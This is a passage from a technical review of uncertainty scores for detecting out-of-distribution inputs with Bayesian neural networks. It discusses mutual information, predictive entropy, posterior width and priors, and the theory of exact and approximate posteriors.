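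Raina therefore compares the logits themselves. Let $z_m$ be the logit that posterior sample $m$ gives to the class with the highest probability in the predictive distribution. Any logit that is not positive becomes $10^{-15}$, and dividing by the total turns the logits into weights:

$$w_m = \frac{z_m}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} z_k}$$

The three proposed scores are

$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_m w_m^2}, \qquad H_w = -\sum_m w_m\ln w_m, \qquad S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_m\big(\ln z_m-\overline{\ln z}\big)^2}$$

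The disagreement score $D$ equals $M$ if all the logits are equal and approaches 1 if one is far larger than the rest. The weight entropy $H_w$ likewise falls from $\ln M$ to 0. Low values of $D$ and $H_w$ therefore indicate an OOD input, as do high values of $S$, the standard deviation of the log-logits. For the logits 10 and 20, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, and $D = 1.8$ out of a possible 2.

All three scores come from work on Bayesian variational autoencoders, which uses likelihoods instead of logits. The analogue for a classifier would use the probability that each network gives to the predicted class. The weights would then be the posterior probabilities of the $M$ networks given that class as the true label, and $D$ would be the effective number of networks left. Weights computed from logits don't have this meaning, and Raina describes them as a proxy.

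A little algebra shows what the proxy measures. If $r$ is the standard deviation of the winning logit over the samples divided by its mean, then

$$D = \frac{M}{1+r^2}$$

so $D$ ranks inputs exactly by $r$. When the logits vary little, $H_w$ is approximately $\ln M - r^2/2$ and $S$ is approximately $r$. The three scores should therefore give nearly the same ranking, and in every test their AUC-ROCs were within 0.15 points of one another. They part company if a winning logit is not positive. One such logit among 500 hardly changes $D$, but its logarithm is −34.5, which can dominate $S$. Raina regards such cases as outliers.

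The ratio $r$ rises with disagreement, but also when the mean logit falls. Winning logits of 12 and 10 have the same spread as 4 and 2, but $r$ is 0.09 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. Some of the scores' success may therefore come from low logits on unfamiliar images. Scoring the same networks by their mean winning logit alone would have separated the two effects.

$D$ had a higher AUC-ROC than mutual information in seven of the eight tests and missed fewer OOD images in all eight. It performed about as well as predictive entropy, with a higher AUC-ROC in four tests and fewer misses in five. Its clearest advantage over predictive entropy was on Places365, where it missed 25.7% of the images and predictive entropy missed 36.9%.

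### Training sets of at most 5,000 images

Raina and Schmah repeated the comparison with much less training data, reasoning that a prior matters most when data are scarce. They used the same eight OOD sets and again drew 500 posterior samples. They trained LeNet-5 on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 digits and a ResNet18 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, using a fifth of each training set for validation. The table gives the average AUC-ROC over four OOD sets, in per cent.

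| Training set | Ordinary network: softmax entropy | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Maximum averaged logit | Class-conditional neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 images | 46.8 | 85.8 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 90.4 |
| MNIST, 1,000 images | 73.3 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| MNIST, 5,000 images | 79.4 | 95.6 | 95.3 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 images | 90.5 | 91.2 | 68.7 | 92.6 | 90.9 |

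On MNIST, predictive entropy and mutual information have similar average AUC-ROCs at every training-set size, but with 500 images they differ on two datasets. Mutual information detected KMNIST better, with an AUC-ROC of 86.1% against 75.3%, and predictive entropy detected Omniglot better, with 99.1% against 93.9%. With 1,000 images, both scores reached 92.2% on KMNIST. This 17-point rise in AUC-ROC for predictive entropy suggests that the network trained on 500 images was unstable, so its KMNIST result is weak evidence that mutual information is the better score.

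Training on more digits improved both scores but gave mutual information no lasting advantage. This is consistent with Jain and Bates's result that mutual information shrinks as the training set grows, because if it shrinks on both digits and clothing, the ranking need not improve.

The gain over ordinary networks on MNIST is large but hard to interpret. With 500 digits, softmax entropy detected Omniglot with an AUC-ROC of 14.5%, so the ordinary network usually gave lower entropy to unfamiliar characters than to digits. It classified only 84.2% of digits correctly, against 92.6% for the variational network. The penalty that keeps a variational posterior near its prior also limits overfitting. Raina and Schmah describe no comparable penalty on the ordinary network's weights, so some of the gain may come from regularisation rather than from averaging over posterior samples.

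On CIFAR-10 the ordinary network was already good, and predictive entropy improved on it by less than a point. Mutual information fell behind everywhere:

| OOD set | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 91.1 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4 | 78.4 |
| Places365 | 93.4 | 60.8 |
| Textures | 96.9 | 56.4 |

### Scores from averaged logits

The scores in the last two columns of the table of averages do not measure disagreement between samples. Raina and Schmah first average each class's logit over the 500 samples. The simpler score is the largest of these averages, and a low value flags the input as out-of-distribution. Unlike predictive entropy, this score retains the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards.

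The other score compares an image's averaged logit vector with those of the training images. Let $d(x)$ be the distance to the $k$th nearest training image, and $d_c(x)$ the same distance when only images of class $c$ count. If $c^*$ is the class with the smallest such distance, the score is

$$s(x) = d(x) + d_{c^*}(x) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c\neq c^*} d_c(x)$$

Raina and Schmah used $k=5$ for MNIST and $k=10$ for CIFAR-10. The first term is large for an image that is far from all the training data. The other two terms add up to a strongly negative number for a clear digit, which is near one class and far from the rest, and to nearly zero for a digit between classes. The score therefore rises for both unfamiliar and ambiguous images. They intended the score to mix epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, but this could cause false alarms on a dataset with many ambiguous digits.

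With 1,000 digits, the neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 20.2%, against 29.7% for predictive entropy and 33.5% for mutual information. On CIFAR-10, the maximum averaged logit was best at 28.0%, against 32.8% for predictive entropy and 50.0% for mutual information. The best results in this study came from scores that use only the mean of the posterior samples and ignore how the samples differ. This saves no computation, since the average still takes 500 passes through the network.

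### The prior as an explanation

Raina and Schmah attribute the collapse of mutual information on CIFAR-10 to the prior. Their MNIST networks used a mixture of two Gaussians as the prior for each weight, while the CIFAR-10 network used a single Gaussian, set with the help of a network pretrained on ImageNet. They argue that a simple prior limits how well the posterior can represent epistemic uncertainty, and that flexible, multimodal priors improve it.

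The two groups of networks differ in architecture, pretraining and data as well as in their priors. Both components of the mixture had mean zero, so it had a single peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Raina and Schmah used the mean-field method for both groups, so the posterior kept the same simple form.

There is a more serious problem in how they trained the MNIST networks. Variational training penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the approximate posterior to the prior. This divergence has no closed form for a mixture, so Raina and Schmah replaced it with an upper bound, the weighted average of the divergences to the two components. The components had standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25. For a weight with posterior mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the part of the bound that depends on the posterior is

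$$-\ln\sigma + \frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{2}\left(\frac{0.75}{0.1^2}+\frac{0.25}{0.5^2}\right)$$

The bracket equals 76. A single Gaussian prior with standard deviation $s$ gives the same expression with $1/s^2$ in place of the bracket, and the remaining terms are constants that do not affect training. The bound is therefore equivalent to a Gaussian prior with $s = 1/\sqrt{76} = 0.115$, so the MNIST networks in effect had almost the same prior as the Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 that Raina had used earlier.

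This removes the contrast that the explanation depends on. Mutual information worked well on MNIST under an effectively Gaussian prior in both studies, with AUC-ROCs of 95.4% to 97.3% in the first. On CIFAR-10, both studies set the prior by the same method with the same constant, but mutual information had AUC-ROCs of 89.8% to 94.8% in one and 56.4% to 79.0% in the other.

Raina and Schmah also cite the prior networks of Malinin and Gales as evidence that richer priors help, but "prior" there refers to a distribution over class probabilities, not weights. The prior over weights may still matter, because its scale can affect the width of the posterior even if the choice between one Gaussian and two made no difference here.

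### The width of the posterior

In one of the two CIFAR-10 experiments, Raina multiplied the standard deviations of the last layer's weights by 100 at test time to make the posterior samples vary more. Raina and Schmah mention no such step in the other.

| | Raina | Raina and Schmah |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet34 | ResNet18 |
| Images used for training | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Classification accuracy | 96.1% | 88.0% |
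| Last layer widened at test time | 100 times | not mentioned |
| Average AUC-ROC, predictive entropy | 94.1 | 91.2 |
| Average AUC-ROC, mutual information | 93.0 | 68.7 |

A smaller network and a tenth of the data would probably make any score somewhat worse, but mutual information fell by 24 points between the studies, while predictive entropy fell by only 3. Mutual information depends entirely on differences between the samples, whereas predictive entropy can work even if they are nearly identical. Posterior width is therefore a better candidate explanation than the prior's shape, but it is unproven because Raina reports no run without the widening.

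How could width change the ranking? Suppose the logits of an input vary independently, each with a small variance $v$. The variance approximation to mutual information then becomes

$$I \approx \frac{v}{2}\Big(1-\sum_{c=1}^{K}\bar p_c^{\,2}\Big)$$

Halving all the standard deviations divides $v$, and therefore the mutual information, by four for every input, so the AUC-ROC does not change. A posterior that is merely too narrow by the same factor everywhere should therefore give the same ranking, at least in exact arithmetic.

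The formula suggests two ways harm could still arise, one of which involves the relative posterior widths of the layers. A logit is a weighted sum of the features in the last hidden layer, so the variance contributed by the last layer's weights is the sum of the squared features, each multiplied by the variance of its weight. Widening the posterior of these weights a hundredfold multiplies this contribution by 10,000, and it may then far exceed the variation from all other layers. Mutual information would then depend mainly on the size of the features and on the bracket in the formula, which is large when the average prediction is uncertain. For the same logit variance, an average prediction split evenly between two classes has about 25 times the mutual information of one split 0.99 to 0.01. The widened score may therefore have done well partly because it resembled predictive entropy, which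 it trailed by only 0.5 to 1.9 points.

The other possibility is rounding. Programs usually compute mutual information by subtracting one entropy from another, and in single precision each entropy has an error of around $10^{-7}$. For an even split between two classes, the mutual information is smaller than this error when the standard deviation of the logits is below about 0.0006. The computed score can then be positive or negative by chance.

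Such errors could produce the pattern in the Textures result. The AUC-ROC is 56.4%, close to chance, which would suggest an FPR95 near 95%, but Raina and Schmah report 54.9%. For both figures to hold, about 45% of one group of images must lie beyond 95% of the other group, while at most a quarter of the remaining pairs are in the right order. Errors of random sign could cause this by placing half of the OOD images far above the confident CIFAR-10 images and half below them. This is a guess, since it requires a very narrow posterior and the paper gives no raw scores. Recomputing the scores in double precision would be an easy way to test this.

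The weight on the divergence penalty also affects the width of the posterior. Both MNIST experiments used a weight of 0.1, which has the same effect on the objective as counting every training image ten times. Toure and Stephens warn that a very low weight can concentrate the posterior until mutual information approaches zero, and report that a higher one generally improves OOD detection. Poorly behaved samples affect dropout networks as well as variational ones, since the dropout networks that Malinin and Gales trained on CIFAR-10 in 2018 also did worse with mutual information than with predictive entropy.

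### Changing only the width in a language model

A cleaner test keeps the trained weights fixed and varies only the posterior around them. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026) did this in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* with RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's original weight matrices and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of them. Training changes only the entries of these thin matrices, and the Bayesian version has a posterior over those entries.

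They used a Laplace approximation with covariance $(\Lambda+\lambda I)^{-1}$, where $\Lambda$ approximates the curvature of the training loss and $\lambda$ is the prior's precision (inverse variance). A lower $\lambda$ gives a wider posterior. They compared three ways of choosing $\lambda$. The first is their own estimate, which they compute from the training data before fine-tuning. The second maximises the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. The third searches for the value that best predicts held-out labels.

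In one experiment, the model sorted news items from AG News into four topics, and the OOD inputs were sentences from film reviews (SST-2). The table gives the AUC-ROC of mutual information as a percentage, averaged over three runs.

| Training and validation examples | Marginal likelihood | Estimate before fine-tuning | Search on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 36.0 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| 256 | 39.6 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
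| 1,024 | 74.5 | 87.1 | 89.2 |
| 4,096 | 94.6 | 90.4 | 92.2 |

With 64 examples, changing $\lambda$ alone moves detection with mutual information from well below chance to 86% or more. The poor detection comes from a posterior that is too wide. Maximising the marginal likelihood gave precisions orders of magnitude below the estimate, and the averaged predictions then classified only 39.8% of news items correctly, against 85.5% with the estimate. The sampled models disagreed so much about familiar news that most film reviews had lower mutual information than the news items.

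With 4,096 examples, the same method matched the others' accuracy and detected OOD inputs best, so whether a low precision helps or hurts depends on how firmly the data constrain the weights. In three sentiment tasks with AG News as the OOD set, the estimate did better than marginal likelihood in all 34 runs, by an average of about 18 points with 64 examples and 2 points with 4,096.

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues also found that the average variance of the logits was inversely proportional to $\lambda$ within a run. Changing $\lambda$ therefore acts roughly like rescaling $v$ in the approximation above, which preserves the ranking while the variance is small. The approximation fails when the variance is large. With four topics, mutual information cannot exceed $\ln 4 = 1.39$ nats, so the scores for the news items and the film reviews are compressed near this limit and their order can change.

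The precision was poorly chosen because the marginal-likelihood formula assumes that the trained weights are the peak of the posterior under the prior being evaluated, but the weights had been trained without any prior. Training them under the estimated prior corrected this. Marginal likelihood then gave precisions similar to the estimate, and with little data it led to better detection than the estimate did under the same training.

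They report the AUC-ROC of mutual information but not of predictive entropy, so the experiment does not show which score is better. It does show that a comparison made at one posterior width may not hold at another.

### Medical records, film reviews and genomes

Correlations between weights may matter as well as their individual widths. Toure and Stephens wrote each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, as in LoRA but trained from scratch, with a distribution over the entries of both. Weights that share a factor then vary together, unlike those in a mean-field posterior. On adult intensive-care records, with newborn records as OOD inputs, mutual information had these AUC-ROCs:

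| Source of the samples | AUC-ROC | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank posterior | 80.2 | 1.8 |
| Mean-field posterior | 77.0 | 5.1 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 73.8 | 6.1 |
| SWAG | 63.4 | 4.7 |

The first three overlap across runs, so their order is uncertain. In a second test, with film reviews as in-distribution inputs and news as OOD inputs, the ensemble scored 65.7% and the low-rank posterior 64.0%, reversing their order. Combining the two looked more promising. An ensemble of five low-rank Bayesian networks, with 20 samples from each, reached 73.1%, though Toure and Stephens trained only one such ensemble.

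They did not report predictive entropy as an OOD score, so the earlier photograph tests by Mukhoti and Kirsch are the more direct evidence for deep ensembles. In those tests, predictive entropy had a much smaller advantage than in the variational CIFAR-10 network.

On the film reviews, Toure and Stephens also compared mutual information with the standard deviation of the predictions. The two AUC-ROCs differed by at most 0.5 points for every kind of model, and the standard deviation's was never lower. They conclude that total predictive variance detects OOD inputs as well as the epistemic part alone. But the standard deviation gave an ordinary network an AUC-ROC of exactly 50%, so it must measure only the spread between samples. They therefore compared two measures of disagreement between samples, which should usually give similar results in a two-class task under the variance approximation.

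Saran and colleagues used the standard deviation to detect coronavirus sequences with networks trained on human RNA. The AUC-ROC was 89% for dropout, 87% for a variational network and 84% for an ensemble of ten. Dropout had the lowest median score on viral sequences, at 0.12 against 0.17 for the variational network and 0.15 for the ensemble, but its median on human sequences was far lower, at about 0.00001.

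Dropout had the opposite problem on a second task, identifying cell types from gene activity. Its median standard deviation on balanced data was between 0.14 and 0.22, although it classified 98% to 99% of cells correctly. Its ranking of the cells correlated only weakly with those of the other methods. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.12 with the variational network and −0.12 with the ensemble. The classifier had only ten units in each layer and a dropout rate of 0.3, so each pass removed about three units per layer, which may be enough to make the predictions vary for any cell, familiar or not.

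## Whether unfamiliar inputs must make posterior samples disagree

The case for detecting OOD inputs by disagreement began with the observation that training on digits leaves the sampled networks free to differ about a shoe. A working detector needs more than that freedom. Four claims have to hold:

1. Networks drawn from the exact posterior disagree about inputs far from the training data.
2. The approximate posterior keeps that disagreement.
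3. Mutual information measures it properly.
4. In-distribution inputs get lower values.

Researchers have criticized all four. Differential entropy needs a separate argument because a Dirichlet prior network learns to produce flat densities by training on outliers that someone chose.

### Exact posteriors and the prior over functions

In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021), Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe argue that Bayes' rule alone does not make posterior samples disagree on unfamiliar inputs. In their thought experiment, the only possible functions are $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input, and the data come from $g$. Suppose $g$ gives each training label a probability of 0.9 and $h$ gives it 0.1. Each label multiplies the odds in favour of $g$ by 9, so if the odds start even, they are about 3.5 billion to one after ten labels. Nearly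 every posterior sample is then $g$, so if the training inputs are digits, the samples agree about a shoe as completely as about a digit. This inference is correct, because the digits provide enough evidence to rule out $h$ at every input.

A neural network can represent far more than two functions, so many of them could fit the digits and still differ on shoes. How much they differ depends on the prior over functions, meaning how probable each function was before training. Designers usually set this prior indirectly, through the architecture and the prior over the weights.

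Henning and colleagues studied it in a case that needs no approximation. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, a suitably scaled Gaussian prior over the weights becomes a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the prior covariance between the values at two inputs. For regression with Gaussian noise, the exact posterior variance at a new input $x_*$ is

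$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \sum_{i}\beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i)$$

where the $x_i$ are the training inputs and the coefficients $\beta_i$ depend on the inputs but not on their labels. The first term is the variance before training, and the sum is the part that the data remove.

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2l^2)$, suits OOD detection. It depends only on the distance between two inputs, so the variance before training is 1 everywhere, and each training input reduces it only nearby. With $l=1$, a noise variance of 0.02 and a single training input, the posterior variance is 0.02 at that input, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and almost 1 at a distance of 3. The posterior variance is roughly a constant minus an estimate of how dense the training inputs are.

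Most networks instead use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With one hidden layer and the variances that Henning and colleagues used, the variance before training is $1.5+\lVert x\rVert^2/(2d)$ for an input with $d$ dimensions. One of their training sets had 20 points in two clusters centred on $(-2,-2)$ and $(2,2)$. The formula gives 3.5 at the cluster centres and 1.5 at the origin, halfway between them, so uncertainty before training is lower in the gap than where the data lie. The covariance between two inputs also depends on the angle between them and does not simply fall with distance.

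The infinitely wide ReLU network fitted the data, but its uncertainty did not follow the density of the inputs. On a second training set of two concentric rings, the RBF kernel gave high uncertainty in the centre and between the rings, but ReLU networks did not. Henning and colleagues also sampled finite networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method that is accurate for small networks. The pattern was similar even at moderate widths, so infinite width does not explain the failure.

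The follow-up, *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021), extends this to two-class classification. Posterior samples from a ReLU network agreed in both logits and probabilities in some regions without training data. The agreement in probabilities matters because mutual information is computed from them.

One reply is to choose a better prior. D'Angelo and Henning show that networks with cosine or RBF units have kernels close to the RBF kernel, and that in two dimensions their uncertainty is low near the data and high in the gaps. The prior over the weights also affects uncertainty. Two weight priors that differed only in whether the variance shrank with the layer's width fitted the same data but gave very different uncertainty elsewhere. Other methods start from the desired prior over functions and search for weights that reproduce it.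 These methods need a set of inputs on which to match the network's prior to the desired one, and the network's prior is unconstrained outside that set. Choosing the set is similar to choosing outliers for training.

A prior that helps detection can also make predictions worse. D'Angelo and Henning fitted 35 points from a periodic function, once with an RBF kernel and once with a periodic one. The periodic kernel reduced the mean squared error on held-out data from 0.029 to 0.014, but it made the posterior confident far outside the range of the data. That confidence is justified if the function is periodic, but it means the posterior's uncertainty can't be used to detect inputs outside that range.

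On images, however, the theory predicts the results poorly. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 images of two digits, treating the labels as −1 and 1, and scored inputs by the posterior standard deviation. The table gives the AUC-ROC in per cent, averaged over five pairs of digits.

| Kernel | OOD: the other eight digits | OOD: FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| RBF, $l=1$ | 84.9 | 89.3 |
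| RBF, $l=5$ | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| RBF, $l=10$ | 88.4 | 99.0 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| Cosine, weight variance 100 | 89.5 | 97.3 |

The ReLU kernel did as well as the others on digits and beat every RBF kernel on clothing. D'Angelo and Henning explain that distance between pixel values is a bad measure of similarity between images. Some clothing images were closer to the training digits than some test digits were, so no value of $l$ could separate the two groups completely.

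Exact inference does not guarantee that posterior samples disagree on unfamiliar inputs, but it can produce enough disagreement to detect images of clothing almost perfectly. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that when nobody knows how well the exact posterior would detect a given OOD dataset, a high AUC-ROC is no evidence that an approximation is close to that posterior. They propose also drawing inputs from regions of low uncertainty and checking whether they look like training data. For the ReLU kernel on digits, the least uncertain points on the planes they examined hardly looked like digits.

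### What approximations do between clusters of data

Samples from an approximate posterior can agree where samples from the exact posterior disagree. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) fitted small networks to two separate clusters of noisy points from a sine wave. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave wider error bars in the gap than at the data, while mean-field variational inference made them about equally wide in both places. The extra uncertainty in the gap was therefore lost because of the approximation, not the network or its prior.

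They found the same problem in standard regression datasets. They sorted the examples by one input variable, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third. On two datasets, about energy use and ship engines, the mean-field networks failed about as badly as a single network with no posterior. A Laplace approximation that treats the network as linear in its weights did not fail this way on any dataset.

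A mean-field posterior has this problem because it draws each weight independently. Take a network with one input and three hidden units,

$$f(x) = w_1\,r(x+1)+w_2\,r(x)+w_3\,r(x-1),\qquad r(u)=\max(0,u)$$

and suppose the training data require $f$ to be 0 at $x=-1$ and $x=1$. If the weights are $(t,-2t,t)$, then $f$ meets both requirements for every $t$ and equals $t$ at $x=0$. Letting $t$ vary with variance $v$ gives a variance of $v$ in the gap and zero at the data, but only because the three weights vary together. If they vary independently with the same individual variances, $v$, $4v$ and $v$, the variance in the gap is still $v$, but at $x=1$ it is $8v$. Training has to make $v$ small to fit the point at $x=1$, and this removes the uncertainty in the gap too.

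*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves general versions of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Suppose a straight line between two inputs passes through the origin. Under a mean-field Gaussian posterior, the variance at any point on the line that is closer to the origin than both ends is at most the sum of the variances at the ends. If dropout is not applied to the inputs, the variance under dropout is a convex function of the input, so between two points it never exceeds the larger of their variances. Both bounds hold for any prior and any optimiser.

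Deeper networks escape the limits in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, both mean-field and dropout posteriors can come as close as desired to any continuous mean and any continuous variance. But training did not find such posteriors. Foong and colleagues compared the standard deviation from each approximation with that from exact inference in the infinitely wide network, at 300 points along a line through two clusters. Between the clusters, the exact standard deviation was often around ten times the approximate one for both methods, and adding layers did not help. When they started training from a posterior with high uncertainty in the gap, training removed that uncertainty, which suggests that the training objective is partly responsible.

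Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, defend the mean-field method for deep networks. The entries of a product of three weight matrices can be correlated even when the entries of the matrices are all independent, so depth can supply the dependence that a single layer lacks. They also compared SWAG with and without correlations between weights in deep convolutional networks and found no significant difference in performance. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) gives an example in which a mean-field network with three layers of 100 units shows clear uncertainty between clusters, while a network with one layer shows little.

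The two sides agree on the theorems but disagree about which approximations training produces. Foong and colleagues point out that Farquhar and colleagues judged approximations mainly by classification benchmarks and by distances between distributions over weights, not by comparing predictions with those of the exact posterior. The 2022 example also came from a search over temperatures from 0.1 to 100, and changing the temperature changes the balance between the prior and the data. The example shows that a deep mean-field network can keep the uncertainty after some tuning, but not that it will do so with ordinary training.

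Another remedy is to fit the approximation to functions instead of weights. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) repeats the two-cluster test, and its method preserves the uncertainty between the clusters, unlike mean-field inference and dropout.

For image classifiers, the lost uncertainty may matter less than these experiments suggest. Foong and colleagues consider it most relevant to regression with few input dimensions, where a new input often lies between old ones, whereas an image of a shoe does not lie on a line between images of two digits. But the problem can also appear with more dimensions. They used predictive variance to choose 50 training examples from the ship-engine data, which have 14 input variables. With exact inference in the infinitely wide network, the test error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 for examples chosen at random. With a mean-field network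 with one hidden layer, the error was 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random examples, because the chosen examples left out whole clusters near the centre of the data. With four layers, choosing by variance was no better than choosing at random.

An inaccurate posterior can still detect OOD inputs. Raina and Schmah found that variational networks beat ordinary ones on small training sets, even though all the variational networks used the mean-field method. The width of the posterior can also matter as much as its form, as the experiment with a language model showed.

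### Mutual information as the measure of disagreement

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* is right that mutual information is not highest for the flat density. Its objection that mutual information changes when a density moves without changing its spread is weaker than its printed values of 0.04 and 0.08 bits suggest. Recalculating them gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so moving the density changes mutual information only slightly.

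A third objection fails because mutual information does meet the paper's requirement that uncertainty rise when a density spreads out without changing its mean. Spreading the density out this way leaves the predictive entropy unchanged and lowers the expected entropy, because entropy is concave, so mutual information has to rise. The paper's example of a violation moves from an even mixture of 0.45 and 0.95 to the uniform density on all probabilities. This changes the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, so the requirement does not apply to it.

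In any case, a detector needs only the right ranking, not a good measure of ignorance.

*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* objects that mutual information compares each sample with the predictive distribution $\bar p$, and so treats $\bar p$ as a stand-in for the truth. According to the posterior, though, the true model is one of the sampled networks, and possibly none of them predicts $\bar p$. The paper therefore compares every sample with every other:

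$$K = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(m)}\,\big\|\,p^{(j)}\big) = I + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p\,\big\|\,p^{(j)}\big)$$

The last term is the reverse mutual information. It cannot be negative, so $K$ is never smaller than $I$. For the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), the mutual information is 0.063, the reverse term is 0.071 and $K$ is 0.134. When the samples nearly agree, the two terms are almost equal, so $K$ is about twice $I$ and ranks inputs in nearly the same order.

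The rankings can differ when disagreement is strong:

| Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Mutual information | Pairwise divergence $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.15 | 0.15, 0.85 | 0.270 | 0.607 |
| 0.999999, 0.000001 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.117 | 0.973 |

In the second row, both samples favour the same class, but one gives a probability near zero to a class to which the other gives 0.3. This makes the pairwise divergence large, and it would be infinite if the near-zero probability were exactly zero. Mutual information never exceeds $\ln M$, so pairwise divergence can separate inputs on which mutual information is close to that limit. However, pairwise divergence depends more on tiny probabilities, which networks may estimate badly.

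The paper tested both scores on networks trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet-O as the OOD set. The table gives the AUC-ROC in per cent.

| Source of the samples | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Pairwise divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain sampling | 60.9 | 67.5 | 68.9 |
| Dropout | 63.1 | 68.2 | 72.0 |
| Ensemble of last layers | 60.0 | 56.1 | 60.5 |
| Ensemble of whole networks | 70.3 | 71.7 | 71.8 |

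Pairwise divergence was the best score for every source, but it led mutual information by only 0.1 points for the ensemble of whole networks, which detected the images about as well as any other source. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that mislead networks, pairwise divergence did better than mutual information for three of the four sources and a point worse for the ensemble of whole networks.

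Mutual information also beat predictive entropy in three rows, unlike in most tests on CIFAR-10. The choice of OOD set may explain this. ImageNet-O contains only photographs that an ordinary network classified with high confidence, which puts any score based on confidence at a disadvantage.

The same group's later results support that reading. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, compared a larger family of scores on 16 pairs of ordinary datasets, including CIFAR-10 with SVHN, using ensembles of ten networks. The two best scores on average were predictive entropy and the sum of expected entropy and pairwise divergence. A score that measures only disagreement came first on just one pair, TinyImageNet with SVHN. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that the datasets contain little noise, in which case including noise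 in predictive entropy would do little to worsen detection.

Schweighofer and colleagues found different results for milder shifts. At telling clean CIFAR-10 images from corrupted copies, disagreement scores did better than the others at intermediate levels of corruption and about equally well at the highest level. This is a reason to use disagreement for some shifts, but replacing mutual information with pairwise divergence does not make disagreement the best score in general.

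### Disagreement about familiar inputs

For networks trained on digits, a detector based on disagreement fails if the sampled networks disagree as much about a digit as about a shoe. This can easily happen near class boundaries, because the data don't fix a boundary's exact position and the samples can put it in slightly different places. Suppose two networks classify a single number $x$, with logit differences of $5(x-0.2)$ and $5(x+0.2)$, and the training data lie between −1 and 1. At $x=0$, the middle of the training data, they give the first class probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, and the mutual information is 0.111. At $x=3$, far outside the data, both probabilities are above 0.999999, and the mutual information is below a millionth. The score ranks these inputs in the wrong order because the networks disagree about which side of the boundary $x=0$ is on but agree about $x=3$.

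*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* shows in an experiment that disagreement among posterior samples depends on the method used to produce them. The researchers trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on rectangles that were closer and closer to squares. The ensemble's uncertainty rose mainly in expected entropy, the aleatoric part, which is roughly what one would want for ambiguous shapes. A Laplace approximation put most of the increase in mutual information and left expected entropy almost unchanged. On polygons that were not rectangles, the ensemble raised both parts, while the Laplace approximation again raised almost only mutual information, so its mutual information rose for both ambiguous and unfamiliar shapes.

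The problem also occurs away from class boundaries. Using a Gaussian process with a ReLU kernel, D'Angelo and Henning compared the test digit with the highest uncertainty to the clothing image with the lowest, and the digit's uncertainty was much higher. This shows that the two groups overlap, but not that the overlap is large. The AUC-ROC of 99.5% implies that the digit had the higher uncertainty in only about one in 200 pairs of a digit and a clothing image.

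*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) raises a more basic objection, that mutual information only estimates the uncertainty that more data would remove, and that the error can be large. This challenges the usual reason for expecting low scores on familiar inputs, which is that mutual information measures this uncertainty and that training has already removed it for inputs like the training data.

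For example, someone who considers every probability of heads equally likely for a coin has a predictive entropy of 0.693 and a mutual information of 0.193. If the coin is fair, the predictive entropy will still be 0.693 after endless tosses, so none of it was reducible. If the probability of heads is 0.99, the tosses will lower the predictive entropy to 0.056, so 0.637 was reducible. The mutual information is the average reduction over the person's beliefs, and the reduction for a particular coin can be far from it.

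Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest interpreting mutual information as how much information the next label would provide about the parameters. They also call it misleading to assume that aleatoric uncertainty stays the same away from the training data while epistemic uncertainty rises. In their view, the right measure of uncertainty follows from the decision to be made and its loss, so squared error leads to variance and log loss leads to entropy. This raises a problem for all the scores in OOD detection, because the task is to decide where an input came from, and the scores measure uncertainty about its label.

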